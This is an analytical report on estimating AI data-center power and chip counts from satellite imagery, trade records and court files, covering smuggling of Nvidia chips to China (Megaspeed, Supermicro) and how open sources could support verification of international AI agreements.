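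The two figures differ by less than 1 percent, which is good evidence that the model can estimate the capacity of this type of tower. It is of little help in estimating the building's IT power. The cooling overhead should lie between 1 and the peak PUE, so with a peak PUE of 1.2 the formula gives an IT power of at least 210.5 / 1.2, or about 175 MW. Yet the Epoch AI page for Omaha lists each building at only 79 MW. If both figures are right, more than half the cooling capacity is spare. Google may have installed extra towers in case some fail, or to leave room for hotter chips, but an analyst can't tell this by counting fans.

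### From IT power to chips

The number of chips follows from the IT power:

chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers processors, memory and other parts that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the computing equipment outside those servers. For servers with chips from companies other than Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74. If each of these chips uses 1,000 watts, a building with 87 MW of IT power can hold 87,000,000 / (1,000 × 1.74), or 50,000 chips.

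The last formula converts the chips into H100-equivalents (H100e):

H100e = chip quantity × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10^15)

The number at the end is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100. If each of the 50,000 chips is twice as fast as an H100, the building has 100,000 H100e.

Analysts seldom know which chips a building contains. Epoch AI usually infers the type from estimates of which chips the owner had bought by then, allowing three months between sale and installation. The effect of this assumption is clear at Omaha, where every building has the same estimated power:

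| Omaha building | Operational | IT power | Compute added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 H100e |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 H100e |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 304,000 H100e |
| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 401,000 H100e |

The fifth building would have ten times the computing capacity of the first, entirely because of the chips it is expected to use. A wrong guess about the chip generation can therefore cause a larger error than a miscounted row of fans. Google could also replace the chips in the first building without changing anything visible in satellite images.

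If a company discloses how many chips it has installed, analysts can work backward from that number to estimate the IT power. Epoch AI trusts this estimate more than one based on cooling, but it rarely has the chip count.

Epoch AI also publishes a cost for each site, which it calculates by multiplying the site's IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt. The $9 billion it gives for Omaha therefore can't corroborate the site's 237 MW.

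### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT-power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 71 and 140 MW. Compute estimates must be less certain, because they add uncertainty about the chips.

There is little evidence for this accuracy. Product specifications suggest that a unit's real cooling capacity could be as much as twice or as little as half the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI says it has not seen errors that large in practice, but it has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases. The model was almost exactly right in both, but a model that came this close only half the time would still have a 25 percent chance of doing so in two cases out of two.

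In other cases, the predictions fell between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value. Some of these reference values are themselves estimates, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips. The largest error was higher at first, and Epoch AI then tuned the model, partly on the reference data. A model nearly always does better on data used to tune it than on new cases. A fairer test would be to publish estimates for new sites and compare them with figures the operators disclose later.

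For some sites, analysts can compare several kinds of evidence. Epoch AI has six estimates of total facility power per building at OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, from sources that include direct reports and its own cooling and chip models. The estimates range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Their agreement is reassuring to the extent that the sources are independent.

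Epoch AI's databases can also depend on each other. Its figures for the chips that Elon Musk's xAI owns come from its analysis of xAI's data centers, so using them to estimate those data centers would be circular. Epoch AI says it avoids this by using only the independent parts of the chip data.

The largest error it describes came from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site, analysts mistook the cooling units for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW. They realized that this was unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. Even a perfect fan count would have given the wrong answer, because a tower that evaporates water can remove much more heat per fan than a unit that only blows air. If the same mistake had produced a figure only 50 percent too high, the analysts might have accepted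 it as plausible for a large building.

Some buildings do not fit the model at all. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious outdoor fans, but it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

### How much of the world's computing power the database covers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presented a database of 13 American sites that together held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of that capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 6 November the estimate was 45 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 78 percent.

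The untracked share could therefore be anywhere from 22 to 70 percent. The range is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate, based on chip sales. Untracked chips are not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It acknowledges that the many data centers below 100 MW could together hold significant computing power.

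Coverage is also uneven between countries. Most sites in Epoch AI's database are in the United States, where local governments often put permits online. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to make the database more balanced, but this doesn't address the lack of public permits in some countries.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a study of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia in northern China, is a good test of how much analysts can learn without American-style permits. It estimates the site's IT power at 170 MW and its computing capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips as of August 2026. Epoch AI says this is only 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center.

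The images are most useful for showing when each building began to operate. A satellite camera can record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves a colored smudge. Epoch AI found such smudges on some of the first building's cooling towers in June 2025. In March 2026, water vapor above the towers suggested the building was still running. Another building had its towers by then, but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it. By May it had moving fans and parked cars, and the analysts counted it as operational.

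They also left out the campus's northern zone because it has less cooling than they would expect for AI. This is reasonable because AI chips produce a lot of heat, but it would miss chips in a building with an unusual cooling system.

Epoch AI used official announcements to partly make up for the missing permits. According to a local government notice, the "completion acceptance" filing for a second building in the western zone was completed around 23 September 2026. Epoch AI took this to mean that the structure was finished, added three months for installing servers, and estimated an opening date of 22 December.

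The chip numbers depend more heavily on reports. One building under construction can reportedly hold 100,000 chips. Epoch AI multiplied this by 76 percent, the reported share of server racks in use across the surrounding Horinger development zone, and adjusted the other buildings' figures the same way. An average for a whole zone may be wrong for any one building. If Huawei filled every rack, the building would hold about 32 percent more chips than estimated but look the same from outside.

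The result is a good description of Horinger's growth but a much rougher estimate of its computing capacity. A critic could accept all the images and still dispute the chip total.

### Checking company announcements at Ajman

Satellite images can also show whether a company has exaggerated its progress. In October 2024 Khazna, a data-center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in Ajman. The Federation of American Scientists study compared Khazna's statements with mostly free images. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement showed disturbed ground and the outline of the site, so this claim was accurate.

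On 21 April 2025, Khazna said the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April showed that parts of the foundation were unfinished, and 18 days was little time for such a large job. Later images made it very likely that the statement was wrong. On 22 August, the steel was only nearing completion, and the eastern end of the foundation was still exposed.

Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the study acknowledges. The company's timetable also slipped. It first said the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it said an initial phase would be completed in December 2026. The images come close to proof here, since anyone can see that a large part of a building is missing. They do not show whether Khazna meant to mislead or was too optimistic.

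### Substations and turbines at Colossus

The same study examined xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, where three substations are visible. The local utility had published a map that listed one at 8 MW and another, then still planned, at 150 MW. The third looked about as large as the second, so the author inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility's announcement of an additional 150 MW supported this. But the utility announced this in May 2025, and the author used an image from October, so the estimate was not a blind test.

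Epoch AI's estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from about 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW. That range includes the published figure, but it would also include almost any figure a company was likely to announce for a site of this size.

Aerial images had more effect on a dispute over gas turbines. According to the study, xAI was eligible for permits for 15 temporary turbines, but images from a flight over the site in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra ones. In July the authorities approved 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The study calls the 35 turbines a clear violation. The images are strong evidence of how many turbines were on the site, but they cannot show whether each one legally needed a permit.

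The study discloses that its author had worked on Epoch AI's database as a research fellow and labeled some of the database's satellite images. Others can easily repeat the study's comparison of Khazna's statements with the images, but its favorable view of Epoch AI's cooling method adds little independent support for that method.

### What Heim and Pilz doubted

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, they thought analysts would struggle to work out the number, type, and power use of a data center's chips.

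According to the study, satellite images can independently verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity, even though they do not show the chips. The study also suggests looking at images taken before the roof went on, since the foundations may show how many rows of racks the owner planned.

Epoch AI has answered part of the objection about power. An estimate within a factor of 1.4 is enough to tell a 50 MW site from a 500 MW one, though not a 100 MW site from a 120 MW one. But this is an estimate of capacity, and Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Heim and Pilz still have the better argument on chips, because the numbers at both Omaha and Horinger depend on information or assumptions from outside the images.

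Better sensors may make power estimates less uncertain. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite that SatVu launched in March 2026, takes thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 m. Such images might show which buildings are giving off heat, including some whose fans are hidden, but they would not identify the chips producing the heat.

### Who uses the chips, and for what

Even a perfect estimate of a site's chips would not show who uses them. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from Oracle, Amazon and others, and the terms for a particular site are often secret. The tenant can also change with no visible sign outdoors. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site, but marks this as "speculative". For Horinger, it names Huawei as the owner of the chips but lists no user.

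Images also can't show whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one for customers, which is called inference. Both uses produce heat and need the same cooling towers. The most useful difference is in the network links between chips, which satellites can't see because they are inside the building. A large training run needs fast links between thousands of chips, while efficient inference can use groups of a few dozen to a few hundred.

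Even inspectors with instruments on the equipment would find it difficult to tell how the chips are being used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that a data center's power use swung by tens of megawatts while Meta was training Llama 3.1, as many chips started or stopped together. To hide this pattern, an operator could add servers to the job gradually, which would slightly reduce performance. Operators could also disguise how hard the chips are working by making training less efficient, which might raise its cost by 20 percent.

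The paper suggests giving inspectors temporary access to the code so they can record what approved work looks like on that system and investigate later departures from it. An analyst with satellite images has no such baseline. She may be able to see the fans turning at Horinger, but they would turn the same way whether the chips were training a new model or answering questions from the public.

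## Following AI chips through trade records and court files

Moving AI chips creates paperwork that can help show how they reached a data center, information that a satellite image doesn't provide. An assembler invoices a buyer for the servers containing the chips, a carrier declares the servers at a port, and somebody finances them. Investigators compare these records to look for diversion, the movement of controlled goods away from their declared buyer, place or use.

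Most of this work concerns Nvidia chips that end up in China. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Conflict Armament Research can trace missile parts because Ukrainian soldiers recover the wreckage. Grunewald and Fist (2025) point out in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that nobody does the same for servers in Chinese data centers. People who collect information inside China also risk retaliation from the authorities. Outside groups therefore have to work mainly from records and interviews.

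### What each source records

| Source | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Customs data | Shipper, recipient, date, declared goods and value | Mislabeled goods, and what happens after import |
| Chinese procurement notices | Buyer, supplier, price, sometimes the chip model | Most private purchases, and how the supplier got the chips |
| Company registers | Directors, shareholders, pledged assets | Where the equipment is, and owners who act through others |
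| Sellers' advertisements | Model, asking price, claimed stock | Whether the stock exists, and whether two sellers are offering the same chips |
| Indictments | Dates, sums and messages that prosecutors obtained | The defense's evidence, and every scheme nobody has charged |
| Journalists' interviews | How the trade works, and the size of some deals | Often the names and documents needed to check the account |

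National customs totals are the easiest to misread. Malaysia imported about $6.45 billion worth of GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes for AI, in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025). Some may have gone on to China, but companies were also building large data centers in Malaysia and would have kept the chips there. Customs codes alone also don't separate AI servers from cheap laptops (3DTested, 2025).

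Records of individual shipments are more useful because they name companies. C4ADS (2024), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. It also sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing. That is a good lead, but the servers sent to Beijing may not be the ones from Taiwan. Customs records can also be false. Chip sellers in China have told reporters that they relabel shipments as tea or toys.

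Advertisements have the opposite problem, since sellers want attention and may exaggerate. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock that sellers claimed implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. The total also counts the same chips more than once if several brokers advertise them.

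### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's computing capacity. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, a practice US rules generally allowed at the time.

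Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total from each end. The first route starts with a list of alleged diversions that add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Supermicro at 141,000 and Megaspeed at 111,000, make up 89 percent of the list. In simplified form, the calculation is:

smuggled total = alleged total × share that really reached China / share of smuggling detected

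Nobody knows the share detected. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25 percent, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud suggest detection rates of 25 and 33 percent. It expects chip smugglers to be easier to detect than drug smugglers, because catching a repeat offender can reveal his earlier shipments. These are loose analogies, and the result depends heavily on them. As an illustration, suppose all the allegations are true and only the detection rate varies:

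- At 80 percent, the total is 282,000 / 0.8, or about 350,000 H100e.
- At 25 percent, it is about 1.1 million.
- At 10 percent, it is about 2.8 million.

Epoch AI also gives two ranges for this rate, 10 to 80 percent in its main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. With 60 percent as the upper limit, the lowest total in the illustration would be 470,000 instead of 350,000.

The actual model produces lower figures because it discounts doubtful allegations. It counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers as diverted, and between none and all of 50,000 Megaspeed chips, then subtracts roughly another 20 percent for inaccurate reporting. Using the midpoint of each range reduces the 282,000 to about 153,000, and dividing that by 25 percent gives about 610,000. Epoch AI instead drew random values from each range many times, which gave a median of 530,000 for this route.

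The second route starts with the resale market inside China:

chips per year = number of vendors × chips per vendor / share sold through vendors

For 2024, the model assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes that vendors handle 57 to 96 percent of smuggled chips, while end users arrange the rest themselves. If 75 vendors each sold 1,600 chips and together handled 82 percent of the smuggled chips, the total would be about 146,000. Sales per vendor is the weakest input, because its range spans a factor of nearly 60 and comes largely from what sellers told reporters. This method's median estimate through 2025 is 700,000 H100 equivalents.

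Epoch AI then averaged the two sets of simulated results, giving more weight to the diversion route. Averaging narrows the interval, which is justified only as far as the two routes' errors are independent. Five of the smaller cases appear on both lists, and there may be further overlap. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips between April and July 2025, and some of these may have been in servers from the Supermicro case. The published interval is therefore probably too narrow.

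### How independent the three estimates are

Two earlier projects made similar estimates. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at around 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, added an estimate for 2025. The medians, in H100e, are:

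| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

(Epoch AI's medians for separate years do not have to add up to its median for the whole period.)

The first two figures for 2024 come from a single estimate. ChinaTalk took the 140,000 chips from CNAS and counted each as a full H100, while Epoch AI converted them to 103,000 H100 equivalents, assuming that about a third were older, slower A100s. Epoch AI's own resale-based estimate also uses CNAS's 2024 ranges for vendors and sales. All three projects relied on many of the same news reports, and Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's analyst gave Epoch AI feedback, so the projects' broad agreement is weak corroboration.

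The estimates also change a lot as new information comes out. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when its analyst added the Supermicro case. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist estimated a 50 percent chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later estimate for that year was 11 times that number.

ChinaTalk had one more independent check. A colleague separately estimated China's total computing capacity from the needs of Chinese AI models, and both estimates came to about 2.8 million H100e. But this match is only weak evidence about smuggling, because smuggled chips make up just 16 percent of ChinaTalk's total. If the true number of smuggled chips were twice as high, the total would rise to about 3.3 million, still well within ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

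### The documented cases

C4ADS (2026) counted only chips that it could find in documents. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

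The 56 chips cost about $30,000 each. If those in the shipments cost the same, there were roughly 440 of them, bringing the documented total to about 500. Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 chips (660,000 in H100 equivalents, because many are faster than an H100). The documents therefore cover about one chip in a thousand.

Much of this gap exists because the two projects tried to count different things. The procurement search covered about half a year of government records, which would miss a private company's purchases. Buyers in those records also bundled chips into multimillion-dollar contracts, and C4ADS counted only the chips that a document named. Customs records similarly miss GPUs that smugglers declare as other goods, such as tea. Epoch AI includes the large schemes described in indictments and news reports, then raises its estimate to account for undetected smuggling.

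C4ADS argues that because such cases appear in public records at all, the problem must extend beyond them. That is a good argument that the true number is higher, but not for how much higher, since five hundred documented chips could be part of a total of 5,000 or 500,000. The documents are much better evidence against a particular university or trading company, because a skeptic can read the contract or shipping record, whereas someone who doubts the 660,000 figure has to argue about detection rates.

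### Megaspeed's 50,000 unaccounted-for GPUs

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and rents out computing power. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records from a Bloomberg investigation cited by Crypto News Navigator. Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, according to a passage quoted by Epoch AI. The difference between the two counts is the 50,000 chips on Epoch AI's list.

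The gap could have several innocent explanations:

- The chips may have been in storage, waiting for a building or a power connection.
- They may have been at sites that Nvidia had not checked, or arrived after it did.
- Megaspeed may have lawfully sold some to other companies in the region.
- Customs data would count a server twice if Megaspeed imported it into Malaysia and then moved it to Indonesia.

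Delay can explain only part of the gap. More than half of the imports were from Blackwell, Nvidia's newest line at the time. Most of these had arrived over six months earlier, yet Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand. These figures also cast doubt on the subtraction. If "more than half" refers to the number of chips, Megaspeed had imported fewer than 68,000 older chips, but Nvidia would have catalogued about 80,000 of them. At least one count must be incomplete, or the counts cover different periods.

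In September 2024 a US official visited Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes. *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic account of a New York Times investigation, reports that officials feared someone would ship the equipment elsewhere after the visit. They also suspected that some chips were already in China but had no conclusive evidence. Nvidia said there was no evidence that anyone had smuggled its chips there. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but the inspection didn't settle the question, because unopened boxes are consistent with both a smuggling operation and a data center that is behind schedule.

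Company records show Megaspeed's close ties to China but not where the chips are. According to corporate records cited in The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix pledged equipment in 2024 to Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Megaspeed's internal documents list $13.3 billion in contracts, including large deals with Apex. But they do not show hardware reaching China, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, a copy of a Reuters report. The $13.3 billion also includes loans, deposits and data-center agreements, so the difference between it and the $4.6 billion in imports is not evidence of more missing chips.

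Alibaba could have had a lawful reason to pay for chips that stayed in Malaysia. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* explains that serving Chinese customers remotely was not necessarily illegal. The United States announced new limits on such remote access only in November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. A 2024 contract may therefore document business that was lawful then but would need a license now.

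Singapore's police have been investigating since February 2025 whether several companies, including Megaspeed, made false declarations when they bought servers. A year later they concluded that there was insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, had committed offenses over the declarations, but they gave her a stern warning for knowingly understating her role in the company. The investigation of Megaspeed itself continues. The main obstacle, according to Head Topics' *Singapore Bars Alice Huang from Re-entry After Megaspeed Investigation Warning*, is that the servers passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia, so the police need records from other countries to trace them further. The police have repeatedly asked the US authorities for help getting information from Supermicro, which had supplied servers.

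The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026. Suppliers now need a license to send them controlled US goods, and the department will normally refuse one. The department cited the risk that advanced chips could reach unauthorized users, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), but a listing does not require a finding that anyone diverted a chip. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, but neither department had disclosed charges against Megaspeed when they described the case in mid-November (Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*). Megaspeed says it complies with the law, and Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

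### Allegation and proof in the Supermicro case

The Supermicro case is further along. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers, and others repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.

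The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods. Of the other two men, Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and Chang is a fugitive.

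| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Sun took part in a scheme to send servers to China illegally | His guilty plea |
| Liaw and Chang took part too | Allegation, which no court has tested at trial |
| Smugglers diverted servers worth at least $510 million in April and May 2025 | Allegation with specific dates |
| They diverted most of the $2.5 billion worth that the company bought | Broader allegation in the same indictment |
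| Supermicro as a company broke the law | Not charged |

Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, because he faces prison for admitting it. It is weaker evidence against Liaw, because Sun has an agreement with the prosecutors, and if he testifies, Liaw's lawyers can ask what he hopes to gain. According to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*, Supermicro said in August 2026, after an independent review, that its current senior managers had not known about the alleged scheme, though the company has an obvious interest in saying so.

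The plea also doesn't establish how many chips reached China, since a conspiracy conviction does not require proof of every shipment. Headlines usually give the $2.5 billion, the value of everything the Southeast Asian company bought, but the $510 million is only about a fifth of that. With the same mix of chips, $510 million would correspond to roughly 29,000 H100e instead of the 141,000 on Epoch AI's list, and total alleged diversions would fall from 282,000 to 170,000. The lower total is probably an underestimate, because prosecutors also allege that the company could not have stored or used most of what it ordered. Still, much of the estimate depends on this one claim, which no court has yet examined at trial.

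Other investigations may produce better records. In August 2026, Taiwan charged nine people, reportedly including an Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, with helping to forge documents for illegal server exports (Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026)). If a court finds that export documents were forged, those documents would show how false entries got into the customs data that outside researchers rely on.

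The indictment also describes the smugglers' attempts to deceive inspectors. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, prosecutors say that Sun and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of nonworking dummy servers before a Commerce Department visit. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded them using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. An inspector who checked only the stickers would have counted the diverted servers as present. Switching on a random sample and reading the serial numbers stored in the chips would be a much better test.

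## What open-source tracking could establish or distort in an AI dispute

Smuggling investigators in the United States enforce American law, but in a dispute between countries, outside evidence would have to show that one had broken an agreement with the other. Existing AI agreements contain little that anyone could measure from outside.

### What governments have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. Only the American statement calls AI "super intelligence," and neither limits what a country may build. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the two countries' summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

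US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the US-China dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The planned incident channel between the two countries still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He suggests one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. The main evidence of such a break-in would be server logs, and pictures of data centers would not help establish it.

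The nearest thing to a limit on military AI came from a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterward that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control. No written statement released after the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A video of a drone strike could not show whether a person had approved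 the strike.

None of these US–China arrangements has a published fact-finding procedure. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a binding treaty, but it relies largely on its members to report on themselves. Researchers' proposals are therefore the best guide to how a stricter agreement might use open sources.

### What the proposals ask of open sources

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that six include satellite surveillance, always alongside other methods. In such a system, open sources could be used to check declared sites, find candidates for inspection, and corroborate other evidence.

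Declared sites are the easiest to check because analysts already know where to look. They can compare the buildings, substations and turbines in a satellite image with what the state declared. The Federation of American Scientists study recommends satellite images for these independent checks and cites the IAEA's imagery team as a precedent. According to the study, ordinary images are much better for tracking construction than for tracking activity at a finished site.

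Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concentrate on the second job. Their main system has six layers: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. They treat satellite images and open-source information as supplements, because a determined state could evade them. These sources would mostly help to pick suspicious sites for inspectors to visit. It would be hard to use them to detect a well-hidden data center, or training spread over many small ones.

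Evasion can create other evidence, however. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a state builds a data center underwater to hide it from satellites. Few companies know how to build underwater data centers, so the state may have to hire a contractor whose staff could reveal the project.

The most detailed plan for corroborating open-source evidence is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have governments locate chips by combining open sources with supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to sites that another member suspects.

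Part of this work is accounting for chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking them through their narrow supply chain rather than relying on spotting secret data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. This would limit hidden capacity, but the limit would be high, at about five times the roughly 200,000 chips at xAI's first Colossus site.

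The draft treaty also prohibits having more than 16 H100e, about $500,000 worth of equipment in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Satellites could not help enforce this limit, because even 100 H100e fit in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

### A site near a 100 MW limit

Suppose a treaty instead limits every data center to 100 MW of IT power, and an outside group estimates one site at 130 MW from its cooling equipment. If the estimate may be wrong by a factor of 1.4, as Epoch AI assumes for its own, the true figure could be anywhere from

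130 / 1.4 ≈ 93 MW to 130 × 1.4 = 182 MW

The site may therefore be legal. The whole range lies above the 100 MW limit only if the estimate exceeds 140 MW, because 140 / 1.4 = 100.

Even an estimate above 140 MW leaves some doubt, because Epoch AI expects only 80 percent of its estimates to be within that factor. The table below assumes that the errors follow a bell curve on a ratio scale and that the analysts have no other information about the site's size.

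| Estimate | 80 percent range | Chance that the site exceeds 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 110 MW | 79–154 MW | 64% |
| 130 MW | 93–182 MW | 84% |
| 140 MW | 100–196 MW | 90% |
| 155 MW | 111–217 MW | 95% |
| 185 MW | 132–259 MW | 99% |

On these figures, the 130 MW estimate seems to meet the balance-of-probabilities standard. It is still a poor basis for a finding, because a legal limit gives companies a reason to build just below it. If 50 sites each had a true IT power of 95 MW, estimation error alone would put about six of the estimates at 130 MW or more. A group that examined all 50 and publicized the highest result would be accusing an innocent operator.

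The estimate does justify questioning the state. The state might answer that some of the cooling towers are spares, as some may be at Google's Omaha site, and the treaty body could not disprove that from an image. It would then need equipment records or a visit.

A second estimate helps if its errors are independent of the first estimate's errors. Averaging two such estimates, each with an error factor of 1.4, reduces the factor to about 1.27. If both estimates were 130 MW, the range would be 102 to 165 MW, entirely above the limit. Two groups counting the same fans and using the same cooling model would not narrow the range in this way.

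### A search for undeclared sites

Searching a country for undeclared data centers is a different problem, because nearly every site an analyst examines is innocent. Suppose there are 2,000 industrial sites and ten of them contain undeclared data centers. A method that finds 90 percent of data centers and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other sites would produce

- 0.90 × 10 = 9 correct flags
- 0.02 × 1,990 ≈ 40 false alarms

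Only 9 of the 49 flagged sites, or 18 percent, would actually be data centers. The method would still be very useful for planning inspections, since inspectors would have to visit 49 sites instead of 2,000. But any given site on the list would probably be a false positive, and the list would miss one data center.

Checking the 49 sites with an equally accurate, independent second method would leave about eight real data centers and one false alarm, but it would also raise the expected number of missed data centers from one to about two. In practice, the two methods might make the same mistakes. A cold-storage warehouse has cooling equipment outside and uses electricity steadily day and night, so it could fool both an image analyst and someone reading power bills.

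The 90 percent detection rate is plausible only for large sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of one image classifier that found every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that their 10 MW detection limit rests on this single analysis.

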